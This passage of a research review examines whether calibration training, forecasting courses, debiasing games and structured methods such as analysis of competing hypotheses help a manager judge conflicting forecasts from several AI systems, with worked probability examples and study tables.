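Even within one field, the links between reasons and systems are new each time. The closest parallel is a waiter who could take up to 17 orders without notes. Chase and Ericsson describe how he sorted each table's choices by type. When four guests wanted blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and Thousand Island dressing, he remembered the initials as "boot". The manager could similarly sort her 15 reasons into stock, transport and money, and note which system gave each.

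The waiter had an easier task than the manager, because his guests chose from a menu. In the laboratory, each order combined one of eight meat dishes, five degrees of cooking, three starches and five dressings, which made 600 possible orders from only 21 items. AI output can include reasons that are new to the manager, and one of those may be decisive. Her experience could even make such a reason harder to remember. If she thinks the disagreement is about transport, she may remember the strike and the trucks but forget the unpaid invoice, as the go players forgot the other stones.

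Using the same categories for every order could also cause confusion. The waiter recalled 88% of the salad dressings from his most recent set of tables but only 25% of those from the set before. Faloon and the second runner made more mistakes as a session went on, but could still recall most of the digits afterwards. They seem to have lost track of where each group of digits belonged. A manager with a dozen open orders might remember a strike vote but associate it with the wrong supplier.

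Her skill with language also creates a risk. If she drops adverbs, as Ericsson and Karat's participants did, she will remember "the carrier usually has spare trucks" as "the carrier has spare trucks", and two systems may then seem to disagree more sharply than they do.

Researchers could test these inferences by giving experienced buyers and novices panels of different sizes, some about deliveries and some about an unfamiliar subject. If knowledge raises the limit without increasing general capacity, the buyers should stay accurate with larger panels than the novices do, but only on questions about deliveries.

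## Whether calibration training helps

Extra reading tends to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, so a manager who reads nine outputs may be overconfident in her answer. Calibration training aims to correct this by showing people how often they are right at each level of confidence. It may not help her judge any single output better, but it could help her decide when to trust a system over herself and when to stop reading.

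### Judge, check, adjust

A trainee answers a question, states the probability that her answer is right, and then learns the correct answer. After many questions, she compares her stated probabilities with her results. If she was right on only 75% of the questions where she said 90%, she should say 75% the next time she feels that sure.

This correction can improve her scores without making her right more often. If she always states a probability *c* and is right in a share *a* of cases, her average Brier score is

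*a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

With *a* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.90, she scores 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21. Lowering her confidence to 0.75 removes the second term and improves her score by 11%, although she still gets a quarter of the answers wrong.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put trainees through 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with detailed feedback after each. The trainees improved considerably, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

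People who improve this fast may have learned something simple, such as lowering all their probabilities a little. That would also explain why the improvement carries over to only some tasks, because the same correction would help only where people are overconfident by a similar amount.

### What the trainees had learned

For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their trainees three months to a year after training. For comparison, they also tested 12 untrained people and eight experts (psychologists and research assistants who knew the research on overconfidence). Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

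| Group | Answers correct | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right. The trained group's error was about half the untrained group's, so some of the benefit appears to have lasted. But the gain was small in absolute terms. Calibration error is one component of the Brier score, and the difference would improve that score by about 0.006, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers asked the trained group and the experts, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible, which may explain some of the difference.

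The experts were right 75% of the time, but their average confidence was only 68%. Knowing that people tend to be overconfident had apparently made them too cautious.

The last column of the table shows how far people's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called a question easy if the two numbers behind it, such as the populations of two cities, were far apart, and hard if they were close. They then calculated

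sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

The trained group was no more sensitive than the untrained group. Its average sensitivity was 0.30, while a perfectly sensitive person would score 1. Across all participants, accuracy fell from 81% on easy questions to 58% on hard ones. At a sensitivity of 0.30, confidence would fall by only about seven points over that drop.

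Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore questioned whether the trained group was really better calibrated. The test was about as hard as the group's training, and the group might have lost its advantage on a much harder or easier one. The researchers also doubted that people could easily learn to adjust their confidence for difficulty. People usually judge how hard a question is by how unsure they feel, so they have no separate measure to correct that feeling.

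### Lower confidence or better judgment?

A more recent study, Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), found the same weakness in a commercial course. It tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the online course, which took three to four hours. The analysts judged statements about city populations as true or false and said how confident they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

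The course combined feedback on practice tests with two techniques, the equivalent bet and the premortem. In the equivalent bet, a manager who says she is 80% sure that an order will arrive on time imagines choosing between $1,000 if it does and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she would rather spin the wheel, she should lower her estimate, and if she would rather bet on the order, she should raise it. In the premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and revises it.

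The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. The analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Their average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure is close to zero only because overconfidence on the ranges cancelled underconfidence on the statements.

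Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered confidence in general and had not taught analysts to recognise which answers they should be confident in. The study had no control group, so they couldn't rule out an effect from taking a second test. But it isn't obvious why practice alone would make people even more underconfident, whereas several parts of the course encouraged doubt. In a premortem, for example, people look for reasons an answer might be wrong, even if they are already too unsure of it.

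A manager's bias could also vary between tasks. If she is overconfident about delivery dates but underconfident about whether a supplier will go bankrupt, training her to be less confident in general would improve her calibration on dates but worsen it on bankruptcies. She would need feedback on each kind of question.

But feedback doesn't always help. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether their answer was right. Another also received a score that took confidence into account, and a summary after each block of questions of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. In *Training to Improve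 Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) did find that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. They treated calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right, because training might improve one without the other.

Changing the task is another way to reduce overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people justify the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. In one experiment, participants had to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later described such changes to the task as moderately successful. A panel that disagrees already supplies reasons on both sides, so the manager would only need to read them before deciding.

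### When feedback misleads

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) raised a more basic objection, suggesting that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They argued that a person who learns each outcome before making her next forecast should expect to be well calibrated, but that without this feedback she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent.

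Suppose the manager gives each of ten orders a 0.80 chance of arriving on time, and all ten have to pass through the same port. If a strike closes the port, all ten arrive late. She will look wildly overconfident, although 0.80 may have been a sensible forecast for each order. Lowering all her forecasts afterwards would be a mistake, because she learns little more from ten late orders with one cause than from one late order.

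Even with unrelated orders, she would need many results. If she gave each of 40 orders a 0.80 probability of arriving on time and was right, the share that did would still typically differ from 80% by about six points by chance. Trainers avoid this problem by asking hundreds of general knowledge questions in an afternoon, but those questions are less like the judgments she has to make.

### An hour's course for forecasters

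The strongest evidence on training comes from forecasts of real events. US intelligence agencies sponsored four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which university teams forecast political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the effects of training some of the volunteers on one team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

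The researchers randomly assigned people to a course or to no training, and forecasters who returned the next year normally stayed in the same group. The course took at most an hour. The first tournament had two versions of it. One taught probability under the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The other taught people to question their assumptions, identify what might cause an event, and consider the best and worst cases.

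For the second tournament, the team combined the two versions. For the third, it added advice on selecting questions and on politics. The political advice was to know who holds power and what they want, consider the rules of institutions, look at other perspectives, and allow for accidents. The later courses also had more pictures and short quizzes.

A comparison class is a group of similar cases that shows how often something happens. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 13% of all countries, and 17% of those in the Middle East, had or were suspected of having nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. American intelligence analysts did not discuss such rates in their assessments, and judged it highly probable that Iraq had weapons programmes. Iraq's history might have justified a much higher figure than 17%, but the rate would have given the analysts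 a lower starting point. The manager could start with how often the supplier's orders arrive on time, and then decide how much a strike vote should change that estimate.

The tournaments used an older form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is twice the score described earlier, so always answering 50% scores 0.50.

| Tournament | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Improvement | Forecasts per question, untrained | Forecasts per question, trained |
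|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% to 11% | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 2.53 | 3.11 |

Trained forecasters did significantly better in every tournament. The abstract gives the gain as 6% to 11%, though it reached 12% in the second year. That is a good result for an hour of training. Few studies of judgment have randomly assigned people and followed them for so long.

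The cause of the gain is less clear. The two courses in the first tournament taught different things but worked equally well. Perhaps both courses were useful, or perhaps any course that makes people think more carefully would have helped. The control group took no course, so trained forecasters might also have done better because they expected to. Trained forecasters don't seem to have worked harder, at least in the last tournament, when they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasts and explanations, compared with 4.1 hours in the control group.

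The analysis also includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If the course led less committed volunteers to quit, those who remained would have been a somewhat better group.

Some of the improvement came from lower confidence. Correcting overconfidence can by itself improve a Brier score by about a tenth, according to the earlier formula. But Chang and colleagues say the training also improved resolution, meaning that forecasters got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, which a general shift towards caution would not achieve.

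### Training, practice and ability

Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often, which could have improved their scores without better judgment. The tournament scored each person's latest forecast every day until the question closed. Suppose two people give a 0.70 chance to an event that does happen. One never revises the forecast and scores 0.18. The other checks the news halfway through, sees that the event has become more likely, and raises her forecast to 0.95. This improves her average score to about 0.09, even though her first judgment was no better.

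The table suggests that more frequent updating explains only a small part of the effect. Trained forecasters' advantage was the smallest of the four years in 2013–14, when they made more than twice as many forecasts per question as untrained ones, and the largest in 2012–13, when the two groups updated almost equally often.

The researchers' statistical models support the same conclusion. When they accounted for the number of forecasts per question, the estimated effect of training shrank by about a fifth at most. They found a significant indirect effect of training through updating in the first and third tournaments but not in the other two, although they claim support in three tournaments in their discussion section. Trained forecasters were also more accurate at the beginning of each year, before they had much time to update.

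Updating may still be a real benefit of the course, which told people to revise their forecasts when new evidence arrived. But a manager who has to decide today about one fixed panel could benefit only from the rest of the course's effect.

A year of forecasting without instruction brought no visible improvement. In the second tournament, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans of the first both scored 0.39. In the third, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers. People who made more forecasts per question, which Chang and colleagues call targeted practice, did score better. But forecasters chose how often to update, so the more interested ones may have both updated more and done better for other reasons.

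In all four tournaments, people who scored higher on tests of numeracy, reasoning with patterns and resisting tempting wrong answers forecast more accurately. After the first year, training showed no sign of helping them more or less than it helped others. Training, updating and the measured traits together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

### Debiasing games and a racing team

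Misjudged confidence is only one of the errors people can make when they read conflicting evidence. The manager may look for reasons that support her first guess, which is *confirmation bias*, or stay too close to the first forecast she reads, which is *anchoring*. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce six such biases with a single training session.

Participants in the two experiments either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The videos explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In the games, players made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

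The games reduced every bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% at follow-up, eight or twelve weeks later. The videos reduced every bias by at least 19% both times. Participants also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered. But every participant received one form of training or the other, so the results can't show how much people would have improved just by retaking the test. The tests also measured biases, and a less biased person won't necessarily reach a more accurate conclusion from a difficult set of evidence.

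*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested one of the games on a more realistic decision. The game teaches players, among other things, to test a rule by looking for exceptions. For example, a manager who believes that strike votes delay deliveries should look for orders that arrived on time despite a strike vote, because finding more late orders could never show that she was wrong.

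The researchers offered the game to graduate students at a French business school. In an ordinary class, the students also solved a case about whether a racing team should enter a race. The prize made racing attractive, but the cold weather made engine failure almost certain. To discover this, students had to compare a graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed, which looked inconclusive by itself, with a graph of races without failures, which used a different scale. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the game.

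Most of the students who had already played the training game (58.8% of 182) still made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not played it. The abstract reports a 29% reduction, but these figures give about 19%. The trained students' written reasons suggested that they had used the evidence in a less one-sided way.

Students' timetables determined who played before the case, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. More careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions, and those who played before the case did score slightly higher on a test of careful thinking. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who played within three days of the case. Of these, 48% of those who played before it chose to race, compared with 73% of those who played after. This gap was larger than the one among all students, so early sign-ups probably don't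 explain the result.

How long the effect lasts is less certain. Among students who had played 11 days before the case, 57% raced, compared with 63% of those who had played about six or seven weeks before. The difference isn't significant, but its standard error is about eight percentage points, so the training could have kept its full effect or lost most of it.

This case is closer to the manager's problem than general knowledge questions are, because students had to relate two pieces of evidence that meant little separately. A person trained to look for contrary evidence might notice sooner that a strike vote in one output casts doubt on the availability of the trucks in another. But all the students saw the same two graphs, so the experiment can't show whether training would help as much with 15 reasons from five systems.

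### Training people to use advice

The manager has to judge advice as well as facts, and poor calibration can make her reject good advice. Suppose she feels 85% sure of a yes-or-no answer, but is right only 65% of the time when she feels that sure. A system that is right 75% of the time disagrees with her. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the probability that the system is right is

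(0.75 × 0.35) / (0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65) ≈ 0.62

She should switch. If she really were right 85% of the time, the system would have only a 35% chance of being right, and she should keep her answer. So knowing how often she is right can change her decision even if she learns nothing new about the system.

In Sieck and Arkes's experiments, participants judging prospective jurors seldom looked at an equation that could have helped them, did worse than it, and were highly overconfident. Telling them the outcomes or showing them their calibration didn't reduce their overconfidence in the first two experiments, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback did in the third. Participants who received it also relied on the equation more and judged the jurors better.

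Automation researchers have tried to teach people about a system's mistakes. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Trainees who had seen the aid fail during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people short tutorials about machine-learning models and their errors, which helped some of them rely on a model more appropriately. Ma and colleagues (2024) instead tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers. Better calibrated people made better decisions with an AI system and relied on it more sensibly in some respects.

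These studies concern one source of advice at a time. Seeing a single system fail teaches a person to check it, which is useful if she would otherwise have accepted everything it produced. The manager already knows that her panel contains a mistake, because two of its forecasts support different decisions. Learning that AI systems can be wrong gives her no reason to doubt the 0.80 forecast more than the 0.20 one.

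She would learn more from seeing examples of the systems disagreeing, followed by the right answer. The quiz teams had this kind of experience and chose the right one of two conflicting systems more often later in the tournament, though changes in the questions and the teams may explain the improvement. A course could show her 50 old orders on which her five systems disagreed, then show her which were right. She might learn, for example, that one system is usually right about transport and wrong about payments.

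### Whether the limit moves

None of these studies varied the number of sources or how much the sources disagreed, though most varied something else. They therefore can't show whether training lets people reliably judge more conflicting AI output.

| Study | What people judged | What else varied |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, training | Probability questions | Number of sessions, type of task |
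| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, follow-up | General knowledge | Difficulty |
| Kelly and Mandel | City populations | Type of answer |
| Martin and Mandel | City populations | Type of feedback |
| Chang and colleagues | Political and economic events | Content of the course, questions each year |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Tests of bias | Game or video, delay |
| Sellier and colleagues | One business case | Delay |
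| Sieck and Arkes | Prospective jurors | Type of feedback |

The forecasting tournaments came closest to the manager's work, because volunteers had to find and weigh evidence from many sources. But the volunteers chose how much to read, and the researchers didn't record the amount in a way that would produce a load curve. A trained forecaster could have done better by using 20 articles well or by stopping after three. The 6% to 12% improvement could have come from a course like A in the invented example, which helps equally at every load, or from one like B, which helps most when there is a lot to judge.

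The follow-up that varied difficulty hints that a manager trained to be calibrated with five outputs would be overconfident with nine. In the same example, untrained managers were right 73% of the time with five outputs and 66% with nine. Suppose calibration training leaves those figures unchanged but teaches a manager to state 73% confidence when she sees five outputs. If her confidence responds to additional outputs as weakly as the trainees' confidence responded to harder questions, it will fall by only two points with nine outputs, to 71%, when she is right 66% of the time. This assumes that adding outputs makes a question harder in the same way as asking about two cities of similar size, which nobody has tested.

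Better calibration could still help a manager avoid opening so many outputs that her accuracy falls. If she knew that she was right 74% of the time with three outputs and 66% with nine, she would open only three, and her limit would matter less. She is unlikely to notice this difference from how certain she feels, so she would have to record her results separately for each number of outputs. If the true figures were 74% and 66%, she would need about 260 orders at each number before the difference reached two standard errors.

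## Structured methods for weighing conflicting evidence

A structured method gives a person a procedure for applying the judgment she already has, whereas a forecasting course is meant to improve that judgment in general. For example, the manager could enter her 15 reasons in a table, judge them one at a time, and work out her answer from the entries.

Guidance from the CIA (1999) gives intelligence analysts two reasons to use structured methods. *Decomposition* breaks a problem into parts small enough to judge. *Externalization* puts those parts into a visible form, so that an analyst doesn't have to keep them all in mind. For example, multiplying two two-digit numbers is easier on paper than in one's head.

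A table would leave the manager less to remember, because it can record which system gave each reason and the manager makes only one comparison per cell. But as with any method of judging reasons one at a time, the manager can still miss how they interact.

### The steps of ACH

The best-known method of this kind is *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles written for the agency's own analysts between 1978 and 1986. Such techniques were optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which reviews blamed partly on intelligence failures. A US law of 2004 then made structured techniques mandatory, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, recount. They list eight steps:

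1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis and draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
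7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would bear on it.

The manager has two hypotheses, that the order will arrive on time and that it will be late. She works across each row before going down to the next. The strike vote is inconsistent with an order that arrives on time, and finished stock in the warehouse is inconsistent with a late one. If the supplier has confirmed the delivery date, she can probably remove the row for that confirmation in step 4, because suppliers tend to confirm dates whether or not they will keep them.

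Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but step 5 of ACH counts only the negative ones. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while its rival has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. ACH ranks the rival higher because its negative ratings total −1 instead of −2, even though almost no evidence supports it.

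The rule echoes the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies Popper, who was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular events, and one conflicting fact seldom rules those out. For example, a strike vote doesn't refute the hypothesis that this order will arrive on time.

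### Counting items and weighing them

Counting inconsistent items can also favour the wrong hypothesis when some items are much stronger than others. An item's strength is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the item would be if hypothesis A were true than if B were true. Suppose A is that the order will arrive on time and B that it will be late. The manager has three unrelated reports. Two slightly favour A, with ratios of 1.5 each. The third is six times more probable if the order will be late, so its ratio is 1/6.

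Two reports are inconsistent with B and one with A, so counting favours A. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios. If she starts from even odds, the odds on A become

1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.375

and the probability of A is 0.375/1.375 ≈ 0.27. She should expect the order to be late.

The five-point scale only partly repairs this. If she rates the strong report −2 and the weak ones −1, both hypotheses total −2 and are equally likely under ACH. Some software also weights each rating by the item's credibility and relevance. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used such a scheme in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, where a very inconsistent item counts for 1 to 4 points. In their worked example, a background check and an informant of unknown reliability suggest that a suspect is a street artist, and a completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. The weighted totals,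 −2.5 for gang member and −4 for street artist, favour the reliable informant's account. Bayes' rule also favours it, giving it a probability of 0.84.

Weights help only if people assign them consistently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and that three items are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5, but they differ in how strong an inconsistency must be before they score it −2, so they give B totals of −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst therefore favours A, the second finds a tie, and the third favours B, although they all read the evidence the same way.

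Replacing the count with Bayes' rule may not be enough either, because correct arithmetic can't make up for poor judgments about how strong each item of evidence is. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a procedure based on Bayes' theorem, and neither made people more accurate.

### A trial with intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half took their scheduled ACH training and then had to use the method on a test problem. The other half did the problem first, using any method they liked, and took the training afterwards.

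Analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of the 12 the detainee had. For example, 75% of one tribe used social media, and so did the detainee. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

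| | Used ACH | Chose their own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the right ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the 12 characteristics | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it favours ACH. Rating every characteristic against every tribe seems to have taught analysts which characteristics were informative, but they didn't use this knowledge to give better answers. In the group without ACH, analysts who judged usefulness well also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). In the ACH group, the correlation was only −0.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows makes people think hard about each item, but that crudely adding up the ratings at the end wastes this effort.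 They call this explanation speculative. With 25 people in each group, the two correlations also differ by little more than one standard error.

The trial does not settle how ACH affects accuracy, because the confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 0.13, and one who gave each tribe's share of the population as the answer would have had about 0.10.

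Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied what the same 50 analysts had written while they worked. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80% of those who could choose their own approach had put the information into a table resembling the one in ACH. The trial therefore mostly compared trained analysts with analysts who had improvised their own structure, and it provides little evidence about people who use no structure.

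The ACH group didn't follow the method closely either. Most of its members counted evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it. Their reasoning was less consistent from one step to the next than that of the other analysts, and they were no more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel add that the ACH group was less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population. ACH has no step for such starting figures, so a manager who follows it could fill in 15 rows without considering how often this supplier delivers on time.

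### Evidence of uncertain reliability

The tribe problem was unusually tidy because analysts knew that every figure was exact. Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel and asked them to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. Participants read a background check that called one of the two "likely" or "highly likely", along with claims from two informants. Each informant had a letter for reliability and a number for credibility, as in real intelligence reports.

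The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. Before seeing the cases, participants gave a probability for each term. "Likely" averaged 68%, and a claim with the top rating averaged 83%. The researchers used each participant's figures to calculate what that participant should have concluded.

ACH did not improve performance on any of the tests. Across both groups, participants recommended the hypothesis they had just rated more probable only 74% of the time. In 65% of cases, their answers agreed with Bayes' rule about which hypothesis was more likely. They were also too cautious. Their final probabilities were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%, when their own figures implied 33 points.

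The six cases formed three pairs. In each pair, the second case was the first with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a perfectly reliable person would swap her probabilities too. People without ACH were off by 0.18 on average and people with it by 0.22, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The extra steps in ACH may have given people more chances to be inconsistent.

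Participants also made a more specific error in their ACH tables. A claim that is as likely to be false as true should affect both hypotheses equally, but participants counted such a claim in favour of the hypothesis it mentioned, giving it about a third of the weight of a claim that was certainly true. A manager could make the same error with an AI output that states a guess confidently, because the guess looks like evidence once it has its own row in the table.

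These participants had read only a one-slide introduction to ACH, so practised users might do better. But the analysts in the earlier trial had taken a proper course, and their accuracy didn't improve either.

### Repeated evidence

Panels of AI systems create a further problem for ACH, because several outputs may rely on the same fact. Karvetski and Mandel describe how people using ACH handled two perfectly correlated clues in the experiment that compared it with Bayes' theorem. The second clue added nothing to the first, but people tended to rate them as two separate pieces of evidence. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see, perhaps because they copied their ratings from one matching row to the next.

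If three of the manager's systems cite the same record of punctual deliveries, a table with one row per reason will list that record three times. Three ratings of −1 against a late delivery would then outweigh the single −2 for the strike vote. She should merge the rows before rating them, but ACH does not include this step.

### Columns or rows

Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the ACH table separately from the rest of the method. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university ready-made ratings of 12 items of evidence for two hypotheses. With strong ratings counted double, hypothesis A had 9 points for it and 10 against, while B had 6 for and 4 against. A person who looks only at the supporting evidence should therefore choose A, while one who counts the opposing evidence, alone or together with the support, should choose B.

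| Layout | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns, as in ACH | 62% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 39% |
| A paragraph of text for each hypothesis | 67% |

Putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns made people considerably less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. Dhami and colleagues think this is because a reader can finish scoring one hypothesis before starting on the next, whereas the ACH layout makes her keep track of both scores as she reads down the page. The result comes from one problem and needs repeating. Layout made no difference in a second test, in which the supporting evidence for one hypothesis turned out to have low credibility, and between 75% and 78% of people in each group changed their choice.

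The same researchers then gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets four problems in the ACH layout. Judging by their choices, 66% weighed both supporting and opposing evidence, and 15% considered only the opposing evidence, as ACH prescribes. Only 19% seemed to consider support alone, although Heuer designed ACH for people who look mainly for confirmation.

Among participants who should have changed their minds after receiving information about credibility, 39 of the 40 who weighed both supporting and opposing evidence did so, compared with 8 of the 11 who relied on supporting evidence and 3 of the 9 who relied on opposing evidence. The last two groups are small, and the researchers inferred each person's strategy from only two choices. Even so, the analysts who relied on opposing evidence, the strategy closest to the rule in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), did worst, and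 most of the others avoided the bias ACH is meant to correct without using a structured method.

### The case for ACH

A 2009 US government handbook calls ACH "a highly effective technique when there is a large amount of data", and a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart found the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reply that the handbook cites no evidence and that the studies behind the review were small or badly controlled. One of those studies, by Lehner and colleagues (2008), divided 24 participants among four groups. It found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people who weren't analysts but had no effect on analysts.

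Larger studies have not shown that ACH reduces confirmation bias. Whitesmith (2019) found that it reduced neither that bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect, some with ACH training and some with only general information about bias. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and they rated his guilt about equally. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH table.

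Defenders can also say that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not produce probabilities. That is a fair objection to measuring errors in probabilities, but the ACH group in the British trial ranked the tribes no better than the other group. Another objection is that laboratory problems are too neat because every hypothesis is given and every fact is quantified. Mandel and colleagues accept that their problem was artificial but see no reason why ACH should work better on a harder one. That leaves the burden of proof with the method's defenders. ACH could still help when analysts must first think of the hypotheses themselves, which these experiments did not test.

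The trials give little support to the argument, made by many intelligence professionals, that an imperfect method is still better than leaving analysts to their intuition. Other methods are available. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to draw trees of frequencies. For the manager, such a tree might start with 100 past orders, of which 60 arrived on time and 40 were late. If a strike vote preceded 6 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, then a third of the orders with a strike vote (6 of 18) arrived on time. Afterward, the analysts' probabilities were closer to those given by Bayes' rule. The share of analysts who chose the hypothesis they considered more probable on all eight problems rose from 53% to 83%. However, the second test came immediately after the lesson. The manager would also need figures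 that she may not have for a dispute over an invoice.

The most interesting defence is Heuer's 2005 argument that the table can show exactly where analysts disagree. The trials with analysts and the graffiti experiment couldn't test this because everyone in them worked alone. It could be useful with an AI panel, because the manager could have each system fill in its own table for the same list of reasons and then compare the cells, without needing to trust the totals. If the systems that answered 0.80 and 0.20 differ only on whether the trucks can reach the warehouse, she knows what to check.

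### Correcting and pooling the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tested *coherentization*, a way to improve judgments after people have made them. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, even though the person belonged to exactly one tribe. Coherentization replaces such answers with the nearest set that satisfies the rules of probability. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the method subtracts five percentage points from each.

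When people judge several possibilities one by one, they tend to give probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose the manager gives a probability of 0.75 that the order will arrive on time, 0.30 that the port will delay it, 0.25 that the invoice will, and 0.20 that something else will. These add up to 1.50. Subtracting 0.125 from each brings the total to 1 and leaves 0.625 for arriving on time. Dividing each by 1.50, which is simpler, gives 0.50. If she pays for a backup supplier when the probability of arriving on time is below 0.60, her decision depends on which correction she uses. In the British trial, dividing by the total worked slightly better, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.15.

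The next step was to pool the analysts by averaging their corrected answers. The table compares the results with what random numbers give in place of the analysts' answers. The last figure for random numbers is the limit as the pool grows, when every tribe gets 25%.

| Average error | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After coherentization | 0.15 | 0.21 |
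| After coherentization and pooling | 0.09 | 0.13 |

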